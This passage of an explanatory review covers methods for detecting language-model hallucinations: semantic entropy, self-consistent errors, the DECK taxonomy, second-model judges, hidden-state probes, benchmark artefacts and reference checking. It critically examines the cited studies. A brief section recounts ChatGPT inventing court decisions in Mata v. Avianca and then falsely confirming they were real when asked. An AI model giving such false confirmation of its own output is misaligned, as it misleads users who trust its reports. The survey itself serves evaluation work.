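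The questions probably explain much of the difference. Mason and Anand included plausible inventions, such as a syndrome with a made-up name, whereas TriviaQA asks about real things. The high scores are also imprecise, because the two models in Meyer and colleagues' study made only nine and eight errors. With so few, a single error rated with full confidence could lower the AUROC by about 0.1. Rewording the request for confidence without changing its meaning changed whether an answer passed a threshold of 0.8 in 4% to 9% of cases.

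A model's confidence ratings can be far too high and still be useful for ranking problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model attempt 87 open research problems in mathematics. It estimated its chance of success at 62% on average and solved 10%, but its ratings had an AUROC of 0.714. The ratings would help a mathematician decide which problems to have the model try first, but not predict how many it would solve.

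### Agreement between samples

A model that guesses a birthday may guess differently next time, so asking again can expose the guess. The difficulty is that "3 July" and "He was born on July 3rd" are different strings with the same meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this, and Farquhar and colleagues developed it in their 2024 *Nature* paper. The method has three steps:

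1. Sample about ten answers to the question at temperature 1. (The researchers also generated one answer at temperature 0.1, to represent the model's best attempt.)
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model compares each new answer with the first answer in each existing group. If each implies the other, given the question, the new answer joins that group. If it matches none, it starts a group of its own.
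3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and calculate the entropy.

With C₁, C₂ and so on for the groups, the semantic entropy of a question x is

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_i P(C_i \mid x)\,\ln P(C_i \mid x)$$

If the token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can replace P. This discrete version worked about as well. The table applies it to ten answers about the researcher born on 14 October, using natural logarithms, so entropy is in nats.

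| Ten sampled answers | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "3 July" five times, "15 June" three times, "1 January" twice | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 | 1.03 |
| "3 July" ten times, in any wording | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Ten different dates | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

Ten correct answers would also score zero, so the method can't separate them from ten identical wrong ones.

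In a 2024 test, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of models and tasks, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. The models were versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral, all far weaker than current ones. The researchers withheld the reference passages so that the models would make enough mistakes to study. They also included consistent errors, which the method was not meant to catch, so the score probably understates how well it caught varying errors in those models.

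The method can also raise false alarms. When Llama 2 answered a question about the launch of BSkyB's digital service, some samples gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The grouping step treated these as different meanings, although both were right. Questions with several correct answers can also cause false alarms. For example, the number of people on a jury depends on the jurisdiction.

Repeated sampling also takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating a single answer, according to *Decoding Memories* (2025). Since many samples start with the same words, Gao, Liu and colleagues reused the calculations for those openings, which made sampling up to three times faster.

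### Errors that a model repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors that sampling misses. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, r₀, and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5. A self-consistent error is a wrong answer whose meaning matches every sample:

$$r_0 \equiv r_1 \equiv r_2 \equiv \dots \equiv r_{15}, \quad \text{where } r_0 \text{ is wrong}$$

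An error is labeled inconsistent if even one sample differs, so the label depends on the sampling settings. Suppose a model gives a wrong one-token answer a probability of 0.9 and the right answer 0.1. At temperature 1, all 15 samples would be wrong 21% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the wrong answer's probability rises to 0.988, and all 15 would be wrong 83% of the time.

The team counted both kinds of error in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights, using TriviaQA and the science question set SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of mistakes as models improve. Larger models may also concentrate their probability on fewer answers, which would turn some inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones.

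Tan and colleagues then tested detectors on each kind of error separately, mixed with right answers. These are the ranges of AUROC over four models and both sets of questions:

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail here. The test used errors that the model repeated in every sample, so nearly all of them would have an entropy of zero. Correct answers can't score lower than that, so the AUROC should be about 0.5 or less. The drops for token probability and P(True) are more informative because selecting errors this way doesn't guarantee them. They suggest that models which repeat an error also tend to give it a high probability and to judge it true when asked, although P(True) still detected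 some of these errors.

A small study by Meyer and colleagues shows the same limit on sampling. They compared each answer with three further samples. One model made nine errors, and for four of them all three samples agreed with the wrong answer. Those four could at best tie with correct answers on agreement, which capped the AUROC at 0.78, and the actual figure was 0.765.

Newer models seem to have the problem too. Pawar and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B and three OpenAI models, the newest of them GPT-5.4, on seven sets of questions and tasks. When a model's answer was wrong, all the samples fell into one meaning group 39% to 99% of the time, depending on the task. For GPT-5.4, the AUROC of standard semantic entropy ranged from 0.48 to 0.62.

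The 99% result came from summaries of invented financial documents and probably overstates how often the models repeated an error. Pawar and colleagues grouped texts whose numerical representations were similar enough, instead of checking whether each text implied the other. Two summaries that differ in one figure could easily end up in the same group. On GPT-5.4's summaries, a measure that used the same similarities without grouping had an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.49 for standard semantic entropy, so the samples must have differed in ways that the grouping hid.

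Token probabilities helped detect some of the wrong answers whose samples formed a single group. But 21% to 56% of these wrong answers, depending on the task, scored as more certain than the median right answer. With an uninformative score, about 50% would.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads a question and another model's answer and rates whether the answer is correct. Its rating doesn't depend on how confident the first model was, so it can reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia however often the first model repeats it. To do this, the judge needs more accurate information about the question than the first model had.

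Models used as judges often share the errors they are supposed to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as correct if they would have given the same one. The effect was especially strong for models from the same company. Changing the type of judge may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised decision models made correlated errors, even when the researchers used more advanced versions. That study covered grading against a rubric, so the overlap may differ for factual questions.

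An obscure person's birthday is hard for any judge to check. If the judge never learned the date either, it can only rate how plausible an answer looks, and 3 July looks as plausible as 14 October.

### The DECK taxonomy

*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) sorts errors by which detector should catch them. The categories depend on whether a model's answers agree across samples and whether its token-level confidence is high. The four combinations are called Drift, Entrenched, Confabulation and Knotted.

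| | Answers vary | Answers agree |
|---|---|---|
| High token confidence | Drift: a different date each time, always with high confidence. Sampling and judges should catch it. | Entrenched: "3 July" every time, with high confidence. Only an independent judge should catch it. |
| Low token confidence | Confabulation: a different date each time, with low confidence. All three kinds of detector should catch it. | Knotted: "3 July" every time, with low confidence. Token probability and judges should catch it. |

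"Confabulation" here has a meaning close to Farquhar and colleagues'. Kim and colleagues use the word for an error that persists through every rewording, and a confabulation in that sense could fall into any of the four cells.

Drift and Knotted are harder to interpret than they look, because an answer with a high probability should come up often. If a model gives 3 July a probability of 0.8, it will write that date in about four samples out of five. Drift can still appear if the high average probability comes from the rest of the sentence, or if the confidence score is a self-rating, such as the P(True) score Chauhan used to measure token confidence in 7 of his 12 tests. A Knotted answer may have many possible wordings, each with a low probability. The low probability then reflects uncertainty about how to phrase the date rather than the uncertainty about the answer that Chauhan suggests.

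He tested the taxonomy on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 500 questions from each of four datasets. The datasets were TriviaQA; HaluEval, a set of factual questions designed for testing hallucination; PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame; and SelfAware, from which he took questions that have no known answer. For each model and dataset, he picked the best of six sampling measures, five token measures and four judges. The table gives the range of AUROC across the three models.

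| Dataset | Best sampling measure | Best token measure | Best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.65–0.81 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.63–0.84 |
| HaluEval | 0.57–0.66 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.54–0.70 |
| PopQA | 0.67–0.79 | 0.69–0.80 | 0.73–0.77 |
| SelfAware | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.53–0.58 |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because Chauhan chose each winner using the same questions he used to score it. Even so, no kind of detector was best everywhere. On TriviaQA, all three kinds did much better with Llama-3-8B than with the two stronger models.

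To sort answers into cells, he chose the cut-offs for agreement and confidence that best separated right from wrong answers on the same 500 questions, so "high confidence" has no fixed meaning. For Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA, it meant a P(True) of at least 0.996. The broad pattern was fairly stable when he set the cut-offs on four-fifths of the questions and applied them to the rest. The largest cell changed in only one of 12 comparisons, although the share of answers in a cell moved by up to 12 percentage points.

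One test covered wrong answers that a judge caught and a sampling measure missed, or the reverse. For Llama-3-8B on PopQA, 72% of these were in the Entrenched and Knotted cells, where the sampled answers agree with each other. In these cases the judge caught errors that sampling missed, as the taxonomy predicts.

For GPT-4o on PopQA, 70% of the disagreements between the sampling measure and the judge were in the Confabulation cell. By Chauhan's definitions, the sampling measure flags every answer in that cell, so the judge missed the error in each of these cases. These misses are about 36% of GPT-4o's wrong answers on PopQA. They contradict Chauhan's description of the cell as one where consistency can't help and a judge can, though he presents the result as support for the taxonomy. The judge was Llama-3-8B, which is much smaller than GPT-4o but had the best AUROC of the four judges on GPT-4o's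 PopQA answers. A judge can evidently miss many errors that sampling catches, even in a cell where the taxonomy predicts that both will work.

Another test checked whether particular kinds of question led to the predicted kinds of error. Questions about famous people and things were expected to produce Entrenched errors, and 87% of Llama-3-8B's answers to them fell in the Entrenched cell. But the test included correct answers, which also tend to be consistent and confident, so the 87% is weak evidence about errors.

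Questions about obscure people and things were meant to produce Confabulation, which was the largest category for all three models, at 38% to 50% of answers. GPT-4o and Gemini also gave some Entrenched answers to these questions. Chauhan attributes this to a model sometimes settling on a common answer, such as "politician", when asked for an unknown person's occupation, and repeating it confidently. If so, neither sampling nor token probability could detect these unknown claims.

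### Confident answers to unanswerable questions

In Chauhan's tests, all three kinds of detector failed on SelfAware's unanswerable questions. He classed between 88% and 93% of the models' replies to these questions as confident fabrications. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 detectors had an AUROC below 0.5, and P(True) fell from 0.675 on TriviaQA to 0.331. No combination of detectors exceeded an AUROC of 0.61. He calls this a universal blind spot. If a model confidently repeats an invented answer, its samples agree, its token probabilities are high, and a judge has no correct answer to compare the reply with.

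The reasoning is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A program marked a reply as correct if it contained a phrase such as "I don't know" or "no clear answer", so searching the model's output for the same phrases would give a perfect AUROC. The detectors that failed were not designed to detect admissions of doubt. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a reply being true, and a model might reasonably assign a low probability to "I don't know", which could explain why the signal reversed. The program also seems to have no pattern that would match a sensible reply such as "Philosophers still disagree about this", so some of the replies it marked as fabrications may have been good answers.

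The estimates are rough because only 36 replies from Llama-3-8B, 47 from GPT-4o and 60 from Gemini counted as correct. GPT-4o's P(True) score was clearly below chance, with a 95% interval of about 0.27 to 0.40, but many of the other scores could easily be due to chance.

The measure of agreement also failed for GPT-4o and Gemini. Exact Match, the best sampling measure on SelfAware, checks whether answers are identical word for word. It gave every answer from these two models a score of zero, which should mean that no two answers matched, yet the fitted cut-off classed all 500 answers from each model as agreeing. Chauhan acknowledges that the constant score makes the Knotted shares for these models meaningless, but it also makes their Entrenched shares of 72% and 71% meaningless. Only Llama-3-8B, with an Entrenched share of 62%, had agreement scores that varied.

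### Which failures each detector can see

The AUROC figures measure how well detectors find false answers, not how well they find unknown claims, overconfidence or gap-filling. Suppose a model guesses a person's birthday as "14 October", which is right, but gives other dates in nine further samples. Semantic entropy rightly flags the answer as one the model probably didn't know, but AUROC counts this as a false alarm because the date is right. A judge that knows the birthday would pass the answer and be scored as correct, although it missed the unknown claim.

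| Detector | Unknown claims | Overconfidence | Gap-filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Can catch guesses spread over many options, but misses a guess that the model finds likely | Can show that wording is too strong for the model's internal confidence, but not that this confidence is itself too high | Can catch a random date, but may favour an invented reference over a real one |
| Self-rating | Can catch an answer that the model rejects on a second look | Can't be relied on, because the rating may be overconfident too | Worked well on trivia but reversed on plausible inventions |
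| Sampling | Can catch changing answers, including lucky guesses, but misses a repeated guess | Can show that a flat statement hides changing answers, but misses a firmly repeated error | Can catch details that change, but misses a repeated invention |
| Judge | Checks whether the answer is true, so it passes lucky guesses | Can notice a firmly stated error if it knows better, but not how sure the first model was | Can catch inventions that conflict with what it knows, but often not obscure ones |

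Overconfidence is the hardest of the three to detect from a score alone, because it also depends on how confidently the answer is worded. A semantic entropy of 1.03 shows that the wording was too strong if the answer was "definitely 3 July", but not if it was "Perhaps 3 July, but I'm not sure". To detect overconfidence, a developer has to compare each answer's score with its wording. Otherwise the detector may mostly flag replies that already warn the reader. Kim and colleagues re-evaluated 14 hallucination detectors on two models and found that they flagged expressed uncertainty more often than confident errors.

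Gap-filling is hard to detect for a different reason. If a model answers "3 July" with high probability every time, these scores will be the same whether it invented the date or copied it from a web page. A judge model trained on that page might also accept the date.

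## Detecting errors from hidden states, other models and documents

A model's hidden states might show whether it invented a date or copied it, even when its outputs don't. Hidden states are the activations that each layer passes to the next, and they contain far more information than the words the model writes. A developer can use a probe to search them for signs of error. The developer can also check a second model's hidden states or a document that gives the right date.

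### Training a probe

To train a probe, a researcher needs a large set of questions with known answers. The model answers them, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. The researcher then records the hidden state h at one layer, often at the answer's last token, and fits a weight to each of its thousands of numbers. The simplest kind of probe calculates

$$P(\text{right}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

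where w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until right answers tend to score high and wrong ones low. The language model itself doesn't change. Some probes are small neural networks, which can pick up combinations that a weighted sum misses.

Probes require little extra computation because the model computes its hidden states anyway. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) compared the computational requirements of 22 detection methods. A well-known probe called SAPLMA added about a tenth of a second per answer, while a method based on agreement between samples needed ten extra answers. But a probe needs access to the hidden states, which companies such as OpenAI and Google don't provide for their main models.

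A probe's training labels record only which answers were right, so the probe will use anything that tends to accompany right answers in the training questions, even if it is unrelated to truth.

### What a probe can learn besides truth

The type of task is one such clue to whether an output contains hallucinations. RAGTruth is a collection of model outputs based on supplied material, in which people marked the unsupported passages. Its tasks are answering questions, writing summaries and turning structured data into prose. For Llama-2-7B, 86% of the data-to-prose outputs contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of the answers and 46% of the summaries. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, wrote a rule that flagged every data-to-prose output and nothing else. Its AUROC was 0.71, about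 the same as SAPLMA's 0.70, and the best method reached only 0.75.

The data was in JSON format, and a probe classified prompts by whether they used JSON, without error, from the hidden states alone. A probe with a respectable score on RAGTruth may therefore mostly be detecting JSON. A simple probe trained on RAGTruth had an AUROC of 0.51 when tested on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions.

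Other benchmarks reveal the answer in their wording. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that four of the six they examined put both a correct and a false answer in the prompt. On one of these, HaluEval, a program that compared the wording of the answers, without access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.98. The other two, HaluBench and RAGTruth, don't have this flaw. On HaluBench, SAPLMA and the researchers' probe both reached about 0.91, but on RAGTruth all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

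HaluBench's labels came from an automated judge, so the probes may partly have learned what that judge tends to reject. The RAGTruth test used only about 100 outputs. A detector that guessed at random could easily score anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62 on a sample that small, so the test can't rule out a weak signal.

A probe can also mistake recall for truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, had Llama-3-8B complete sentences such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed a wrong answer as driven by an association with the subject. "Chicago" is such an answer, because Obama's name often appears near that city's. (The paper's example of a correct answer is that Obama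 studied in Chicago. He taught there but studied elsewhere, so the researchers seem to have made the same kind of error.)

Existing detectors separated right answers from wrong ones well when the wrong answers didn't depend on the subject, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93. When an association drove the wrong answers, AUROCs were 0.48 to 0.69. These association-driven errors made up only 16% of the model's errors overall, but about 29% for the most popular subjects, which users are most likely to ask about.

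Cheang and colleagues conclude that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling something it learned, not whether it is right. If so, probes are better suited to detecting unknown claims than false ones. A probe would probably flag a birthday that the model made up, even if it happened to be correct, and miss a wrong birthday that the model remembered from an inaccurate web page.

### Probes on new subjects

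Probes that rely on such clues tend to fail when the questions change. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes earlier evidence that they transfer between similar tasks, such as two kinds of factual question, but not between very different ones.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to stop the probe from relying on clues such as an answer's length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to recognise whether that word labelled the answer correctly. They paired every kind of answer equally often with the correct and the incorrect label, so a probe that had learned only that right answers tend to be short would do no better than chance.

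The researchers trained these probes on TriviaQA, using three small models, and tested them on PopQA and on only the questions from HaluEval. The AUROCs were 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA. The new probes beat ordinary ones in five of six comparisons, with an average gain of 0.05 across all six. Some of this gain may come from the fact that the new probes also read the hidden state at a different token, the added word.

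Small neural networks usually did better than weighted sums, which Bhandari and colleagues take as evidence that a single direction in the hidden states doesn't capture everything about correctness. The labels may explain part of this, because they depend on whether the word matches the answer's correctness, and no weighted sum of the two can detect a match. A model could therefore represent correctness along a single direction and still produce this result.

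### Adding a second model

Probes do better than most output-based detectors on self-consistent errors, the wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample. Tan and colleagues trained a small neural network on each model's hidden states at the last token of the answer. They tested it on the question set it was trained on and on a different one, using TriviaQA and SciQ. These are the ranges of AUROC across four models:

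| Hidden states used | Test questions | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answering model's | Same set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The answering model's | Different set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |
| Both models' | Same set | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |
| Both models' | Different set | 0.89–0.95 | 0.79–0.88 |

Semantic entropy did little or no better than chance on the same self-consistent errors, so the hidden states contain information that agreement between samples doesn't provide. But these errors were still harder to detect than inconsistent ones, especially on a new set of questions.

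The second model helps because models often repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model, trained another probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined the two scores:

$$\text{score} = (1-\lambda)\,s_{\text{first}} + \lambda\,s_{\text{second}}$$

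They chose the weight λ that worked best on a separate set of examples. On self-consistent errors, adding the second model raised the AUROC by an average of about 0.06 on the same question set and 0.08 on a different one.

Much of the gain seems to come from using a second model with more factual knowledge. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-7B wrote the answers, and a detector using only its hidden states had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter model raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845. Adding Llama-3.1-70B instead raised it to 0.879, with a best λ of 0.85. With Qwen2.5-72B, the best λ was 1, so the detector used only the second model's hidden states. This is similar to using the second model as a judge, except that a probe reads its hidden states, so it doesn't have to generate a verdict. A second model would probably add little for facts that neither model is likely to have learned,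 such as an obscure researcher's birthday.

A second model can read any text, so this approach also works on answers from models whose hidden states are private. *Grounding Probes* (2026) uses only an observer model's hidden states to detect claims that a supplied document doesn't support. It doesn't test a probe on the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, so it can't show how much accuracy is lost without them. Its training and test examples all come from RAGTruth and follow the same annotation rules, so the probe may have learned those rules instead of how to tell whether a claim has support, as the paper acknowledges.

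### Unanswerable questions

Detectors that look only at outputs did little better than chance on the unanswerable questions in SelfAware. Chauhan tested whether Llama-3-8B's hidden states were more useful by training a probe on the model's right and wrong TriviaQA answers, then applying it to Llama's replies to the unanswerable questions. At the last layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.72 on TriviaQA but 0.44 on SelfAware, which is no better than guessing.

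The probe used a compressed version of the model, so Chauhan repeated the test at full precision. The last layer, layer 32, again did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.43. Layer 8 scored 0.63, layer 16 scored 0.47 and layer 24 scored 0.61. After he corrected for testing four layers, only layer 8 was distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.51 to 0.73.

This is weak evidence that the model has an internal sign of its ignorance. Only replies that admitted ignorance counted as right, and there were 36 of them. The probe was trained to tell right trivia answers from wrong ones but tested on picking out abstentions, so it could have failed even if it detected ignorance well. Training a new probe on the unanswerable questions didn't help, but only 18 of its training examples counted as right.

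### Fourteen methods and three kinds of error

An average AUROC doesn't show which errors a method catches, so Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods separately on each of their three categories: semantic illusions, which some rewording of the question corrects; confabulations, which persist through every rewording without any sign of doubt; and expressed uncertainty. Some of the methods try to correct errors as well as detect them. The tests used the same short questions as the labelling, and the same two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters.

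The researchers labelled the errors twice, once without telling the models they could answer "I don't know" and once after telling them. The table shows the averages for seven methods that detect errors by estimating uncertainty. The last two rows show the share of detected errors corrected by uncertainty-based methods that also attempt correction.

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
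|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score, no permission | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Hallucination score, permission | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, no permission | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Missed, permission | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Corrected, no permission | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Corrected, permission | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

The methods gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues don't count as hallucination. The methods missed half of the confabulations that remained when the models were allowed to abstain. A developer who tested a detector on all errors together might therefore overestimate how well it catches confident errors.

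However, "expressed uncertainty" is a label for the question, not for the reply that a detector was given. The researchers gave the methods only the original question. They let the model abstain only for labelling, which turned most of the confabulations into expressed uncertainty. So in many of these cases, the detector probably flagged a wrong answer stated without hedging, to a question on which the model would have abstained if allowed, as a good detector should.

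The combined miss rate for confabulations and expressed uncertainty, weighted by how common each was, is about 33% or 34% under either labelling. We would expect this if the methods were tested on the same replies and only the labels changed.

The 50.4% average miss rate also applies to a small group of errors. When models were allowed to abstain, confabulations made up only 4% of errors, so the ones the detectors missed were about 2% of all errors, compared with about 23% for missed semantic illusions. The average also hides large differences between methods, with a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points. Miss rates cover only wrong answers, so a method that flagged every answer would have a miss rate of zero.

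### Which signal suits which error

Kim and colleagues then grouped the uncertainty-based methods by the signal they use. Methods based on the model's wording were best at detecting expressed uncertainty and worst at detecting confabulations, which contain no words of doubt. Methods based on internal signals were the best of the three groups at detecting confabulations. Methods based on agreement between samples corrected the most semantic illusions, probably because a model that sometimes gives the right answer is likely to give it in some samples.

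This pattern makes sense, but it is based on very few methods. Only two use wording, and one of these, UQ Heads, also counts as an internal method, so the comparison between wording and internal signals depends heavily on the other. A third method counts as both internal and agreement-based.

Methods that supply outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations they detected, far more than other approaches did, but they still corrected fewer confabulations than semantic illusions. Adding documents helps only if they contain the missing fact, and these methods added documents at similar rates for all three kinds of error.

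Some of these results may follow from how the errors were labelled. A confabulation is by definition an error that rewording doesn't correct, and the labelling also varied the decoding settings, so it had already excluded every question that a change of wording or sampling could fix. A correction method that makes similar changes was likely to do badly on the questions that remained. Kim and colleagues reply that the methods had no access to the rewordings or the labels, and that the gap also appears for methods that don't reword anything. This answers the concern that information leaked from the labelling into the tests, but it doesn't remove the effect of selection.

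The results for outside information are less affected, because a new document can supply a fact that no rewording would bring out. The detection results are also less affected, except that a detector that looks for words of doubt has an advantage on replies that contain them. It is unclear whether the findings apply to larger models, or to long answers that mix true and false claims.

### Benchmarks with machine-written errors

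Testing detectors on several kinds of error helps only if the test errors resemble those that models make in ordinary use. Many benchmarks instead use false answers that a model was told to write. In the first version of *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs*, Marín (2026) argues that detectors learn to recognise the style of these answers.

His detector uses a sentence encoder, which turns a question and its answer into two points on a sphere. For each pair in a set of good answers, he finds the direction from the question to the answer, and then he averages these directions to get μ. The score of a new answer is

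$$\Gamma = \hat{\delta} \cdot \hat{\mu}$$

where δ is the direction from the new question to its answer, and the hats mean that both directions have length one. The score is 1 if the new answer lies in the typical direction and falls as it points elsewhere. This table shows the AUROC for each combination of benchmarks:

| Direction taken from | Tested on HaluEval questions | Tested on HaluEval dialogue | Tested on TruthfulQA |
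|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval questions | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| HaluEval dialogue | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |

Marín summarises the results as 0.76 to 0.99 within a domain and 0.50 on average across domains, but the within-domain range leaves out the 0.68 for dialogue. A developer who tested this detector only on HaluEval's questions would think it nearly perfect, although it is useless on the other benchmarks.

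The writing-style explanation is less certain. People wrote the false answers in TruthfulQA, so machine style can't explain that benchmark's results. The average direction also comes only from good answers. The detector may fail across benchmarks because a good reply in a dialogue differs from a good answer to a quiz question.

Marín's contrasting test has a similar problem. For 142 questions about finance, medicine and law, he compared good answers, all written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with invented answers written by a person. One invented answer claimed that FDIC, the US agency that insures bank deposits, stands for "Federal Department of Inflation Control". A single direction separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.96 and worked almost as well across subjects, but the detector could have been separating a model's prose from a person's. A fairer benchmark would use right and wrong answers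 that one model gave to the same kind of question while trying to answer correctly.

Detectors' failures across domains may be partly fixable. In *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2026) studied geometric measures of a model's internal states and found that many were sensitive to the type of task. A simple adjustment for this raised AUROC by as much as 0.34 on tests that mixed several domains. They also found that different measures detect different kinds of hallucination, so a detector that works across domains may still miss some kinds of error.

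### Splitting an answer into claims

The most direct way to check a birthday of 3 July is to look it up. Longer answers first have to be split into individual claims, because a single sentence can contain several. "The chemist, born on 3 July 1961, taught at Leeds and won a national prize in 1998" contains separate claims about her birthday, birth year, job and prize, and any of them could be false while the others are true.

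A person or program then finds a document for each claim and decides whether the document supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. If no document mentions the prize, the claim lacks support but might still be true.

Splitting text into claims could also improve the detectors that don't use documents. Chauhan suggests measuring agreement and token probability for each claim, which could distinguish a confidently repeated mistake from changing guesses in the same biography, but he hasn't tested this. It is hard to match claims between samples that arrange the facts differently, and to decide which token probabilities belong to a claim that can be worded in many ways.

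To catch a wrong figure, a checker has to compare it with the figure in the document. Marín notes that his detector cannot distinguish a claim that US deposit insurance covers up to $500,000 from a correct answer, since the wrong figure appears in the same kind of sentence as the right one. He suggests that the error would be detectable if one supplied a document with the right figure and measured whether the answer lies closer to the document than to the question. But an answer with the wrong figure would probably lie almost as close to the document as one with the right figure.

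### Checking references

Checking a reference means confirming that the work exists and that it supports the claim. To confirm that it exists, a reader can search for the title in a library catalogue, an index of journal articles or a database of court decisions. The authors, year and journal should match too, because an invented reference can include the name of a real researcher. A failed search doesn't prove the work was invented, since the index may be incomplete or the title slightly wrong.

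Asking a model whether its own reference exists is no substitute for looking the reference up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a case in a New York federal court, lawyers filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real and received false confirmation. A search of a legal database would have exposed the invented decisions. In 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm.

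Finding the work settles only the first question. Suppose a model writes that chewing gum improves recall and cites a paper:

| What the model cites | Does the work exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A paper that nobody wrote | No | There is nothing to read |
| A paper on chewing gum and recall, with the wrong year | Yes, if the search allows for the mistake | Perhaps |
| A paper on chewing gum and tooth decay | Yes | No |
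| A paper that found a small effect in one group of students | Yes | Only a weaker claim |

A program that only searches for titles would pass the last two references, although neither supports the sentence as written. Someone has to read the paper or have a language model compare it with the claim, but that model may also make mistakes.

A reference can also pass both checks even when the claim is false. The two research reports on bixonimania, the eye disease that researchers made up, described it as a disease, so a chatbot that cited them would have given a findable reference that supported its claim. To catch this error, a checker would have to judge whether the source was reliable.

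### What a document can't reveal

Checking a claim against documents doesn't show whether the model had good grounds for making it. If the model guesses "14 October" for an obscure researcher and the public register happens to give that date, the guess passes. The reader gets a true answer but no warning that the model will probably be wrong about the next obscure researcher.

A checker that splits an answer into claims can miss overconfidence. It may reduce both "Perhaps she was born on 14 October" and "She was definitely born on 14 October" to the claim that she was born on that date, which the register confirms. If the model had only a staff directory that listed birth months, "definitely" was unjustified, but the checker would miss this unless it kept the word and compared it with the evidence the model had.
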